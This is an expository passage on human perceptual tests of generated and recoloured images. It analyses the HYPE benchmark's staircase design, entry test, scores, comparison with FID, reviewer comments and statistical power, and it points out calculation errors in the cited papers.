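Other teams kept the colour test almost unchanged, so we can see how consistent its results are. In *PixColor*, Guadarrama, Dahl and colleagues (2017) showed each original and its recoloured version in random order for one second each, using 500 photographs and five workers per photograph. They tested their own program and retested the earlier ones.

| Program | Zhang and colleagues, 2016 | Guadarrama and colleagues, 2017 |
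|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' full method | 32.3% ± 2.2 | 29.2% ± 1.0 |
| Program by Larsson and colleagues | 27.2% ± 2.7 | 30.9% ± 1.0 |
| PixColor, average of three attempts | | 33.9% |

The two older programs swapped places between the experiments. Chance could explain the gap between them both times, so the results don't contradict each other and give no good reason to prefer either program. Each program's score moved by three or four points between the experiments, about the size of PixColor's lead over both in 2017. That lead is believable because the same team tested all three programs with the same procedure. It would mean much less if Guadarrama and colleagues had instead compared PixColor's score with the published 32.3%.

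*Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization* warns that absolute scores may differ between runs of this test. Without hints from a user, its network fooled people 18.6% of the time. With one minute of a user's help, the figure rose to 27.0%, or 30.0% if the program also suggested colours. The gain from the user's help is informative, but the 18.6% can't usefully be compared with the 32.3% from 2016.

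PixColor first predicts colours on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells and then sharpens them to fit the picture. In a side experiment, Guadarrama and colleagues skipped the prediction and showed workers the true colours, reduced to that grid and enlarged again without sharpening. These images fooled workers only 29.6% of the time, about as often as Zhang's program did, although every colour was essentially right. With sharpening, the same true colours fooled them 43.6% of the time. In a one-second look, people evidently notice colour that spills over the edges of objects at least as well as they notice a wrong colour. The score therefore measures visible flaws of any kind, not just the program's skill in guessing colours.

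PixColor can also colour the same photograph in several ways. Guadarrama and colleagues had workers choose the best of three attempts for each photograph, then showed the winners to new workers, who were fooled 38.3% of the time. New workers are essential because the ratings used to pick a winner tend to overstate how well it does. *Colorization Transformer* (2021) reports fooling people 42.3% of the time with its best single set of attempts, and 62% when human ratings picked the best of three for each photograph. It concludes that people preferred those versions to the real colours. But each attempt had only five ratings. If the ratings that picked the winner also supplied its score, luck alone would produce most of the increase. If every attempt had the same 42% chance of fooling each rater, the best of three would average about 60%.

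In *GANalyze*, Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019) adapted the paired test to entirely generated pictures. They had altered images from the BigGAN generator to make them easier to remember, and needed to know whether the changes made them look more or less real. Workers saw a generated and a real picture of the same kind of object side by side for 1.6 seconds, then pressed a key to choose the one they thought was generated. Because the two pictures shared only a category, the conversion to single images is less doubtful here than for recoloured photographs.

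The main refinement was a stricter check on attention. In every series of 100 pairs, 20 were vigilance trials, whose generated pictures the team had made deliberately unrealistic by feeding the generator extreme random numbers. The team blocked anyone who caught fewer than 65% of these from further work and discarded that series. Zhang and colleagues had used their control pairs to check the group as a whole, whereas this rule removed individual workers. Someone who guesses throughout still has a 13% chance of getting 13 or more out of 20, but is very unlikely to get through several series that way. Workers could do up to 17 series, at $0.50 each.

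Goetschalckx and colleagues had 4,137 judgements for each degree of alteration and found no sign that the changes affected how often workers spotted the fake. They only needed to compare versions of the same images, and a paired test with one pool of workers allows that without establishing how realistic the images are in absolute terms.

In October 2026 Xu and colleagues collected human rankings to check TRIG, their automatic measure of texture. Twenty-four unpaid participants each judged 200 pairs of pictures, choosing the one with the more realistic surface texture, such as fur, foliage or fabric, or answering "tie". The pictures came from eight generators and two separate sets of real photographs, and any two of these ten sources could be paired. This design moved further from the original question of whether people can tell generated images from real ones, because often both pictures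 in a pair were generated.

In a forced choice, a judge who can't tell has to guess, which adds noise and leaves no record of the uncertainty. Allowing ties records it. When participants compared the generators DiT and StyleGAN-XL, they preferred DiT 42 times and StyleGAN-XL 16 times, and called 44 ties. DiT's win rate is 63% if each tie counts as half a win, as Xu and colleagues count it, and 72% if ties are left out. The win rate also depends on how readily each participant calls a tie, which is a new kind of response bias.

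Using two sets of real photographs helps identify judges who see differences where there are none, because some pairs show two real photographs. Vigilance trials, which include an obviously bad fake, only catch judges who miss differences. With ten sources, only about 107 of the 4,800 pairs would have compared one real set with the other, enough to reveal a strong false preference but not a slight one. Both real sets finished clearly above all eight generators.

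The order among the generators is less certain. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two groups of twelve, the two groups' rankings of eight generators and one real set usually agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.92. But the generators' confidence intervals overlap, and one preference that Xu and colleagues call consistent, for SiT-SDE over SoFlow, is based on 27 choices against 18, with 38 ties. If participants had no preference between the two, a split at least that uneven would still occur almost one time in four.

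## HYPE: a standard test with paid judges

Earlier teams had each designed their own test, so nobody could safely compare fooling rates across papers. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues at Stanford proposed a fixed procedure for any generator, called HYPE (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation). They considered the earlier human tests ad hoc and wanted one that gave the same result when repeated. They presented HYPE first at a workshop, with results for faces only, and then at NeurIPS, with animals and objects as well.

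HYPE has two versions, both single-image tests. HYPE-time measures how long a picture must stay on screen before people can tell whether it is real. HYPE-infinity sets no time limit and counts mistakes. The judges are Mechanical Turk workers, 30 for each generator and type of picture, and nobody takes part twice. Half the pictures come from the generator and half from the photographs it learned from.

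### The timed version

In HYPE-time, each picture follows a countdown from three to one, at half a second per number. The picture appears for the current exposure time, and then four masks replace it in turn. The judge answers "real" or "fake" and immediately learns whether the answer was right. An adaptive staircase then sets the next exposure time, between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds.

Each block shows 150 pictures, the first for 500 milliseconds. Every judge completes three blocks, which takes about an hour, including more than 11 minutes of countdown. The experimenters find the exposure time that occurred most often in each block and average the three times to get the judge's score. The generator's score is the average of its judges' scores, and a higher score is better.

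The mode is a rough summary. If exposures change in steps of 10 milliseconds, there are 91 possible values, so the most common value in a block of 150 pictures may occur only a few times, unless the judge is stuck at one of the limits.

Judges' accuracy rises gradually with exposure time, so a judge with a threshold of 500 milliseconds would still do better than guessing at 400. The threshold is therefore less sharp than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they interpret a score of 500 milliseconds as meaning that generated pictures are indistinguishable from real ones up to that point, after which differences begin to show.

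The feedback also affects what the score measures, as it did in the test by Salimans and colleagues. By the last block, a HYPE-time judge has been told whether each of at least 300 answers was right, so the score describes people with a good deal of practice on that generator. Zhou and colleagues included the feedback because judges in their pilot studies were far less consistent without it, though they conceded that nobody gets such feedback in everyday life.

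### Where the staircase settles

The rule for changing the exposure determines which accuracy the test aims at. Suppose a judge is right on a share p of pictures at the current exposure. A mistake lengthens the next exposure by U milliseconds and a correct answer shortens it by D. The average change per picture is

$$(1-p)\,U - p\,D$$

which is zero when

$$p = \frac{U}{U+D}$$

The exposure settles around the value at which the judge's accuracy is U/(U+D). A judge who does better than this gets shorter exposures, which make the task harder, and a judge who does worse gets longer ones.

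Zhou and colleagues give a target of 75% and steps of 10 milliseconds up and 30 down. For those steps the formula gives 10/40, or 25%, and no judge can settle there, because guessing gets 50% right. Someone who guessed throughout would lose 10 milliseconds per picture on average, reach the 100-millisecond floor after about 40 pictures and stay close to it. Every generator, even a perfect one, would score 100 milliseconds. The published scores go as high as 439, so the experiment can't have followed this rule.

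The formula gives exactly 75% if the steps are reversed, to 30 up and 10 down. Zhou and colleagues call their procedure "3-up/1-down", which also fits steps in a ratio of three to one. The text most likely swaps the two numbers. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021), a book chapter by four of the HYPE authors, repeats the original steps and target two years later.

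The staircase may instead require three correct answers in a row for each step down. Psychologists often name staircases after the number of answers that trigger a step, and in the paper's description, the exposure falls when the judge "consistently" answers correctly. With this rule, p³ replaces p in the formula.

| Rule | Accuracy at which it settles |
|---|---|
| Up 10 ms after a mistake, down 30 after a correct answer (as printed) | 25% |
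| Up 30 after a mistake, down 10 after a correct answer | 75% |
| Up 10 after a mistake, down 30 after three correct in a row | 63% |
| Equal steps, down after three correct in a row | 79% |

None of these rules accounts for all the results. On small face pictures from StyleGAN, judges with unlimited time were right 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Under any of the last three rules, guessing raises the exposure time from its initial 500 milliseconds, and with steps of 30 up and 10 down it would reach the limit of 1,000 after about 50 pictures. StyleGAN should therefore have scored well above 500, but it scored 439, which would mean that a different group of 30 judges could tell the pictures apart in less than half a second.

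Practice may explain part of the difference, since the timed judges saw 450 pictures with feedback and the untimed ones only 100. In any case, the times in milliseconds can't safely be taken as how long people need to reach 75% accuracy, but ranking the generators by these times gives the same order as the untimed test.

### Unlimited time, and a test to get in

HYPE-infinity is simpler. Each judge sees 50 real and 50 generated pictures, chosen at random from 5,000 of each kind, with no time limit. The score is the error rate, meaning the share of all 100 pictures that a judge gets wrong, averaged over the 30 judges. Zhou and colleagues also call it a deception rate, though, and write that a score of 10% means only 10% of images deceive people. A judge takes about ten minutes, and a test costs about a sixth as much as HYPE-time.

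In both versions, workers must first pass an entry test of another 50 real and 50 generated pictures by judging at least 65% of each kind correctly. The test therefore excludes workers who give nearly every picture the same answer, as well as those who lack skill.

To pass, a worker must get at least 33 out of 50 right on real images and on generated ones separately, which someone guessing would do about once in 3,700 attempts. Zhou and colleagues estimate one in a thousand, based on the chance of getting 65 out of 100 overall. A worker who is right on 60% of both kinds in the long run would pass about 6% of the time, compared with 61% for one who is right on 70% and 99% for one who is right on 80%.

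A HYPE score therefore reflects the judgments of workers who have shown they can recognise GAN pictures. A generator would presumably fool more people in an unscreened crowd, but how many more is unknown because Zhou and colleagues don't report how many workers failed. They say other users may change the 65% pass mark, and two teams that chose different marks would get different scores for the same generator.

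The generated pictures in the entry test came in equal numbers from several GANs, so that the test wouldn't favour people who were good at spotting pictures from just one. But a worker could then pass without being able to spot pictures from the best GAN. If there were two crude GANs and two good ones, a worker who caught every crude fake and guessed on the rest would get about 75% of the generated pictures right.

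Judges earn $1 for the entry test and then $0.02 for each correct answer, so for 100 pictures a judge who guesses earns about $1 and a perfect one earns $2. The bonus gives judges a reason to look carefully. It also pays the same for real and generated pictures, and judges know that half are real, so according to signal detection theory they earn the most with a neutral cut-off, which favors neither answer.

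### Faces

The main comparison used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, which Zhou and colleagues cropped and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained four GANs on these images. The last two columns below are calculations from the pooled error rates.

| Generator | HYPE-time | HYPE-infinity | Errors on generated faces | Errors on real faces | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
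| StyleGAN | 439 ms | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% | −0.04 | +0.29 |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| BEGAN | 111 ms | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 2.63 | −0.22 |
| WGAN-GP | 100 ms | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.68 | −0.28 |

HYPE-time couldn't separate BEGAN from WGAN-GP. All 30 judges of WGAN-GP had a modal exposure of 100 milliseconds, the shortest the test allows. They might have recognised its faces as generated in much less time, but the test can't measure that (a floor effect). HYPE-infinity did separate the two generators, and the gap of 1.05 in d′ is about twice the gap between ProGAN and StyleGAN.

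Errors on real faces rise together with errors on generated ones. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern, which Zhou and colleagues find counterintuitive. When real and generated faces make more similar impressions on judges, a cut-off between the two puts more pictures of both kinds on the wrong side.

The judges also leaned towards "generated" with the crude generators and towards "real" with the good ones. With StyleGAN, they answered "real" about 61% of the time, even though they knew half the faces were generated and earned nothing extra for that answer. People who look for flaws and answer "real" when they find none would behave this way.

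### More real than real?

Zhou and colleagues call a score above 50% "hyper-realism", meaning that generated images look more real than real ones. StyleGAN's 50.7% would barely qualify. Hyper-realism corresponds to a negative sensitivity (d′).

StyleGAN's d′ of −0.04 is too close to zero to show that people accept its faces more often than real ones. The judges accepted generated faces only 1.5 percentage points more often. Each acceptance rate comes from 1,500 answers, so the gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points even if all the answers were independent.

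Gray and colleagues found hyper-realism in faces from StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN. Their ordinary volunteers had a d′ of −0.47. A judge with that d′ and no bias towards answering "real" or "fake" would get about 59% of pictures wrong, so HYPE-infinity could detect an effect of that size.

In the 2021 chapter, Krishna and colleagues add that hyper-realism is relative to the real pictures in the test, some of which look less realistic because of their low resolution. A photograph of a face can look artificial when reduced to 64 pixels. Generated images could then be judged real more often than the photographs by looking slightly more like what people expect of a photograph, without depicting faces more accurately.

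StyleGAN itself also scored lower on larger images. Zhou and colleagues tested a version trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It scored 27.6%, or 19.0% without a setting that holds back unusual outputs. The d′ is 1.2 with the setting and 1.8 without, compared with practically zero for the small faces. The photographs and the training differ too, so size may not explain all of this, but large faces do offer more places to find a flaw. Zhou and colleagues describe the FFHQ model as the best they evaluated, although its score is far below the 50.7% for small faces.

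HYPE-infinity can also measure a generator's progress during training. Krishna and colleagues report scores for StyleGAN of 29.5%, 45.9% and 50.3% at three successive points in training. Borji, in a 2021 update of the earlier review, argued that people can't inspect enough pictures in a reasonable time for such tests to be usable during development. Testing three checkpoints is feasible, but automatic scores can be run after every few hours of training, and paying 30 new judges each time would soon become impractical.

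### Animals, objects and thumbnails

For the NeurIPS version, Zhou and colleagues added ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, and used only HYPE-infinity for both. From ImageNet they chose three subjects that earlier work had found easy to generate and two it had found hard, all at 128 by 128 pixels. BigGAN appears twice below because they tested it with and without truncation, a setting that limits unusual outputs.

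| Subject | BigGAN, truncated | BigGAN, not truncated | SN-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 18.4% | 20.2% | 12.0% |
| Samoyed (a dog breed) | 19.9% | 19.7% | 5.8% |
| Library | 17.4% | 22.9% | 13.6% |
| French horn | 7.3% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Baseball player | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Each of these fifteen figures comes from a new group of 30 judges. Krishna and colleagues report significant differences only between SN-GAN and BigGAN, and only on the three easy subjects. For baseball players, the images from all three generators were so bad that almost nobody made mistakes. HYPE-infinity therefore has its own floor, at zero errors.

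A generator's score can depend more on the subject of the images than on the generator. SN-GAN's libraries fooled judges more often than BigGAN's French horns. An average over the five subjects would be 7.6% for SN-GAN and 13.0% or 14.4% for BigGAN. It would mostly reflect how many easy subjects the experimenters included.

The four GANs that made the faces scored much closer together on CIFAR-10. StyleGAN reached 23.3%. The other three scored 14.8% (ProGAN), 14.5% (BEGAN) and 13.2% (WGAN-GP), too close for the test to rank them. Krishna and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 is harder than faces, but the scores support that only for StyleGAN and ProGAN. BEGAN and WGAN-GP both did better on CIFAR-10 than on faces, where WGAN-GP scored only 3.8%.

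Judges found real pictures harder to recognise in CIFAR-10 than in the face set. Those judging WGAN-GP rejected 11.1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs as fake, compared with 5.9% of the faces. A thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels shows little detail, whether it is real or generated, so a poor generator's flaws are harder to spot. The two generators' results on CIFAR-10 therefore presumably don't mean that they were better at making horses and trucks than faces. A score of 13% on CIFAR-10 is not equivalent to 13% on faces, even with the same test, pay and entry rule.

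### The comparison with FID

Zhou and colleagues conclude that FID is not correlated with human judgement. They compared six results, four from CelebA and two from FFHQ.

| Generator and photographs | HYPE-infinity (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, CelebA | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN, CelebA | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN, FFHQ, truncated | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, FFHQ, not truncated | 19.0% | 4.4 |
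| BEGAN, CelebA | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP, CelebA | 3.8% | 43.6 |

A rank correlation compares the order of two lists. Here it would be −1 if FID and the judges agreed perfectly, but it is −0.03. With only six results, though, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even a fairly good automatic score could fail that test.

The outcome also depends on one row. The StyleGAN faces that judges couldn't tell from photographs have by far the worst FID, three times that of WGAN-GP, whose faces almost never fooled anyone. Among the other five rows, the correlation is −0.8. FID may have failed badly on the StyleGAN faces, or there may have been a mistake in preparing the pictures for the calculation. The table doesn't show which. Even without that row, the comparison mixes FIDs measured against two different collections of photographs, and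 such FIDs aren't on the same scale.

Krishna and colleagues extend the comparison to two more automatic scores. KID, the Kernel Inception Distance, compares the same kind of network features as FID by a different formula, and precision is meant to capture realism separately from variety. Their tables give these values for the four GANs on CelebA and on CIFAR-10:

| Generator | KID, CelebA | KID, CIFAR-10 | Precision, CelebA | Precision, CIFAR-10 |
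|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| ProGAN | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| BEGAN | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.654 | 0.654 |

Eight pairs of values agree to three decimal places, although one set describes faces and the other describes animals and vehicles. Somebody must have copied the columns from one table into the other. At least one set is therefore wrong, and because readers can't tell which, the correlations of KID and precision with the judges' scores are unusable for both collections.

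The FID values differ between the two tables. For CIFAR-10, Krishna and colleagues print a correlation with the judges of +0.6 for FID, which would mean that FID tended to give better scores to the less convincing generators, and −0.8 for precision. Recalculating from their own table gives −0.8 for FID and +0.6 for precision, so the two values seem to have been swapped. With the sign corrected, FID matched the judges' results fairly well, but four generators are too few to prove it, especially when the judges' results didn't separate three of them.

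On ImageNet the chapter reports correlations of −0.377 for KID (p = 0.02) and −0.282 for FID (p = 0.01). Both come from the same fifteen results, so the weaker correlation can't have the lower p-value. Calculated from the values in the table, the correlations are −0.45 for KID and −0.36 for FID, and neither is significant. Comparing the models within each subject is more useful. On lemons, Samoyeds and libraries, the judges preferred both versions of BigGAN to SN-GAN, and FID agreed with them in five of the six comparisons.

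HYPE's data therefore don't establish that FID is unrelated to human judgement. The two show one very large disagreement, whose origin is doubtful, and a clear disagreement about truncation, but they agree reasonably well on most of the rest.

### What the reviewers asked for

NeurIPS published the three reviews of the paper by Zhou and colleagues, and all were favourable. One reviewer called the timed test clearly defined and very well founded on psychophysics. No reviewer mentioned that the printed steps lead to 25%. The area chair reported that the authors' reply had strengthened the case and recommended the paper for a talk at the conference.

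The strongest objection came from a reviewer who argued that equal differences in HYPE score don't correspond to equal visible differences in realism, so HYPE can show which generator is better but not by how much. The results for faces support this. StyleGAN scored about 10 points more than ProGAN, and BEGAN only about 6 points more than WGAN-GP, but the gap between BEGAN and WGAN-GP is larger when measured in d′.

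Converting the scores to d′ partly answers the objection, because d′ is measured in units of the spread of the judges' own impressions. If the model's assumptions hold, a change from 1 to 2 then means the same as a change from 2 to 3. Krishna and colleagues don't make this conversion, but readers can do it using the separate error rates in their tables. No similar conversion is available for HYPE-time scores, which are in milliseconds.

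The reviewer also worried that knowing half the pictures were fake would bias the judges. Krishna and colleagues answer in their chapter that workers on Mechanical Turk talk to each other on forums and would eventually find out the proportion. Later judges would then approach the task differently from earlier ones, so telling everyone the proportion puts them in the same position. This is a good reason to reveal it in a test that is supposed to give the same result next year, although doing so makes the task less like seeing a picture online, where nobody knows how many are generated.

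Two reviewers pointed out that the test ignores diversity. Krishna and colleagues accept this and suggest combining HYPE with recall, an automatic score for how much of the variety in the real pictures a generator covers. There was also a request for each judge's individual answers, so that others could recalculate the scores and see whether some people judge differently from the rest. The published tables give averages over 30 judges, so a d′ calculated from them is probably somewhat too low.

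The same reviewer noticed that two HYPE-time scores lay outside their confidence intervals. Zhou and colleagues had given StyleGAN's small faces a score of 439.4 milliseconds with an interval from 306.7 to 400.8, and ProGAN's a score of 363.7 with an interval from 227.0 to 304.7. Either the scores or the intervals must be wrong. The 2021 chapter omits the table for those faces but still gives both scores in the text, almost unchanged. If the intervals were correct, StyleGAN's score would be nearer 350 milliseconds, which would be even harder to reconcile with judges guessing when they had unlimited time.

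### What became of it

The Stanford group wanted HYPE to be a service as well as a method. Researchers would upload a generator to a website and receive a score, in as little as ten minutes if enough judges were available. Krishna and colleagues were still advertising the site in 2021. On their project page, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues also announce a competition, with one leaderboard for CelebA and one for FFHQ. They invite people to submit models through CodaLab, a platform for sharing experiments. Both leaderboards appear to be empty.

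Within months, *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism* applied the HYPE procedure to pictures of flooded streets. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) adapted it for a far larger experiment with 41 generators. Both changed the details, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the originals. Borji had warned that small differences in the interface, fees or duration make human results hard to replicate from one paper to the next.

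Some of HYPE's creators soon tried to do without the judges. In *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality*, Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues (2019) described human labels as inefficient and expensive to collect for each image, and trained a program to predict them. According to Borji, the program was 66% accurate.

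## How many judges and images a test needs, and what they cost

For each generator tested with HYPE-infinity, Zhou and colleagues recommend 30 judges who each assess 100 pictures, which costs about $60. Whether those 3,000 judgements are enough depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect and how much the judges differ. The published tables give a standard error with every score, so readers can see how precise a $60 test is.

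### What 3,000 judgements are worth

StyleGAN's large faces had an error rate of 27.6%. If all 3,000 judgements were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.276 \times 0.724}{3000}} = 0.0082$$

or 0.8 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues instead estimated it by bootstrapping. They drew 30 judges at random from the original 30, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the score. After 10,000 repetitions, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about three times the figure for independent judgements.

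The square of that ratio, about 8.6, is the design effect. Dividing 3,000 by 8.6 gives roughly 350, so the test was about as precise as one in which 350 people each judged a single picture.

As with Denton's fifteen volunteers, the loss arises because the same people answer many times. If each judge sees m pictures, the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in single answers that comes from differences between judges. For this test ρ is about 0.08. That sounds negligible, but the formula multiplies it by 99.

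The judges' underlying error rates had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Error rates of 15% and 40% would both be unremarkable, even among judges who had passed the same entry test.

Adding judges is therefore much better than giving each judge more pictures. The table shows the standard error for different ways of collecting 3,000 judgements, if the judges differ as much as these did.

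| Judges | Pictures each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 200 | 3.3 points |
| 30 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 150 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.8 |

If each of the original 30 judges saw 200 pictures instead of 100, their pay would double, but the standard error would fall only from 2.4 to 2.3.

The paired colour test by Zhang and colleagues has a standard error of 2.2 points, which implies a design effect of 3.2 and a similar correlation, with ρ about 0.06. The design effect is smaller mainly because each judge saw only 36 pairs, not counting controls.

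An estimate based on thirty people is rough. If the judges' scores were normally distributed, the true design effect for StyleGAN's large faces could be from about 5.5 to 16. Across the 25 HYPE-infinity tests, the same calculation gives design effects from 1.0 to 25, with a median of 8.5.

The low values come mostly from the small celebrity faces, with 1.0 for ProGAN and 2.0 for StyleGAN. When hardly anyone can tell the pictures apart, most judges score near 50%, so their scores vary little. The highest value comes from SN-GAN's baseball players, which had an average error rate of 2.8% but a standard error of 1.5 points. One judge who guessed throughout and 29 who each made one or two mistakes would produce both numbers, though the published averages can't confirm that this happened.

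### The smallest difference a test can detect

A test's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The difference between two generators must then be at least

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84, or z(0.80), allows for bad luck in the sample. With standard errors of 2.4 and 1.8 points, the smallest detectable difference is 8.4 points. If both are 2.4, it is 9.5. A HYPE-infinity test with 30 judges per generator can therefore reliably detect differences of about 8 to 10 points on images like these.

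StyleGAN's large faces scored 27.6% with truncation and 19.0% without. The 8.6-point difference is about the smallest the test can reliably detect. If that is the true difference, about one in five repetitions of the test would miss it.

Zhou and colleagues report a t-statistic of 8.3 for this comparison, but their own standard errors give

$$t = \frac{27.6 - 19.0}{\sqrt{2.4^2 + 1.8^2}} = \frac{8.6}{3.0} \approx 2.9$$

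Treating all 6,000 judgements as independent would give a t of 7.9, so the printed value may come from a calculation that ignored the differences between judges. The conclusion still holds, since a t of 2.9 with 58 degrees of freedom has a p-value of about 0.006, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the printed value suggests.

These two sets of images also scored 363 and 241 milliseconds in HYPE-time, with standard errors of 32 and 30. Those figures give a t of 2.8, although the paper reports 2.3. In this case the timed test cost more but separated the two sets no better than HYPE-infinity did.

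Detecting smaller differences takes many more judges, which quickly raises the cost. On images of libraries, the two versions of BigGAN differed by 5.5 points, but with 30 judges per version, Zhou and colleagues could reliably have detected only a gap of 8.3 points or more. Detecting a true gap of 5.5 points would take about 70 judges per version. For lemons, where the scores differed by 1.8 points, it would take more than 700. If the true gap between Zhang's program and the one by Larsson and colleagues was the measured 5.1 points, the colour test had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

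*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) makes the same point about people choosing between the outputs of two AI systems. If people prefer one system in a share 0.5 + δ of comparisons, detecting that preference with 90% power takes about 2.63/δ² judgements. For a system that wins 56% of the time, that is 731 judgements. Studies typically collect 500 or fewer, which is too few to detect such a preference reliably, so failing to find one is not evidence that the systems are equal.

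Showing both generators to the same judges can reveal smaller differences without more judgements. HYPE recruits new people for every test, so one generator may get sharper judges by chance, which skews the comparison. Using the same judges removes most of this effect. Suppose 30 people each judged 100 pictures for each version of StyleGAN, and their underlying error rates on the two versions had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented value). The smallest detectable difference would fall from 8.4 points to about 4.8. Separate groups would have to be three times as large to match that.

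Judges who see both sets of pictures apply what they learn from the first to the second, so half of them should see the sets in the opposite order. The same judges also won't be available when somebody tests a new generator next year. HYPE's separate groups therefore make sense for a permanent benchmark but are wasteful for comparing two versions of one model.

### Pictures are a sample too

The judges in a test are a random sample of the people who could have taken part, and the images are a random sample of what the generator could have produced. A small sample of either limits how far the result generalizes.

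Some images from the same source are much harder to judge than others. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people judged generated images correctly about 76% of the time overall, but their accuracy on single images ranged from 32% to 99%. For real photographs it ranged from 28% to 92%. A test with only a few images could therefore make the same generator look very good or very bad, depending on which images it includes.

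If every judge sees the same pictures, the standard error of the average score satisfies

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JI}$$

where J is the number of judges and I the number of pictures. The three variances describe how much judges differ, how much pictures differ, and how much single answers vary for other reasons. More judges shrink the first and third terms but leave the second untouched.

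Suppose a team compares two generators using 20 pictures from each, and the difficulty of the pictures has a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented but plausible figure). Even with infinitely many judges, the difference between the generators would have a standard error of 15 × √(2/20), or 4.7 points, so the test could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. With 1,000 pictures from each generator, that limit would fall to about 2 points.

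Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that this ceiling applies to psychology experiments in general. Adding participants raises power, but with few stimuli it can level off far below 100%. They believe many researchers don't expect this, and cite a review of one field whose studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. Analysing only participants' average scores can also make a difference look significant when it comes from the particular stimuli used.

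Their remedy is to give every participant different stimuli. If thirty people each respond to their own set of 15 pictures, the test covers 450 pictures instead of the 15 it would cover if everyone saw the same set, and it needs no more answers. Judd and colleagues show that using different pictures for each participant always gives more statistical power. If 450 pictures are too many to prepare, a researcher can divide the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 pictures.

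Generated pictures cost almost nothing to make, so there is seldom a reason to reuse them. HYPE mostly avoids reuse by drawing pictures at random from a set of 5,000 generated ones, so that thirty judges see about 1,300 different pictures between them. Adding judges also adds pictures, and the bootstrap over judges already includes most of the variation that comes from which pictures were chosen.

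*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) supports the same choice with a different kind of crowd test, in which workers checked descriptions of what single units in a neural network respond to. The researchers calculated that, for a fixed budget, one or two workers per input gave the lowest error, so they chose two workers and 90 inputs for each unit. Ten workers per picture are useful for finding out which pictures fool people, but are a poor way to measure how often people are fooled on average.

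Experiments in which the same items appear under both conditions need less data. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, drew small samples from a very large experiment on how fast people recognise words and counted how often a small but real effect was significant.

| Words | 20 people | 40 people | 80 people | 120 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
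| 20 | 17% | 25% | 42% | 51% |
| 40 | 21% | 41% | 69% | 76% |
| 80 | 37% | 62% | 83% | over 80% |

With all 1,020 participants, even 20 words gave 99.8% power, because each word appeared in both conditions and a hard word slowed people down in both. The same design works for comparing programs that colour photographs, since each program can colour the same photographs. Generators that make pictures from random numbers cannot share pictures, so the ceiling applies fully to them.

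Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 people each responding to 40 items. But they derived that rule from reaction times, and it doesn't apply to yes/no answers about pictures.

### Showing that people do better than chance

A researcher may only want to know whether people can tell a generator's pictures from photographs at all. If their true accuracy is p, the number of independent judgements needed for 80% power is

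$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The formula uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because we test only for accuracy above 50%. The second column below is calculated with this formula, and the other two multiply it by design effects from HYPE, 2 for StyleGAN's small faces and 8.6 for its large ones.

| True accuracy | Independent judgements | Design effect 2 | Design effect 8.6 |
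|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 2,700 | 5,400 | 23,000 |
| 54% | 960 | 1,900 | 8,300 |
| 59% | 190 | 380 | 1,600 |
| 70% | 36 | 73 | 310 |

The first row is the accuracy Salimans and colleagues measured for generated handwritten digits. Their 2,000 votes were too few to detect such a small advantage over chance reliably, even if every vote was independent. The second row matches the 54% accuracy for portraits in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. If each judge saw a hundred pictures, confirming that result would take about 20 judges with the smaller design effect and 83 with the larger.

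The smaller one is the better estimate if all the judges are close to guessing. It is too small if a few people can recognise most of the fakes, as seems to have happened with lines of generated handwriting. A pilot with ten or twenty judges gives a first idea of which case applies.

A planned study can also end up too small if it ignores how individual judges tend to rate. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares ways of simulating such studies from existing ratings. When the simulation modeled each judge's behavior across items, a significant result required a larger budget. For one collection of toxicity ratings, the best number of judges rose from 9 to 20.

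### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "indistinguishable"

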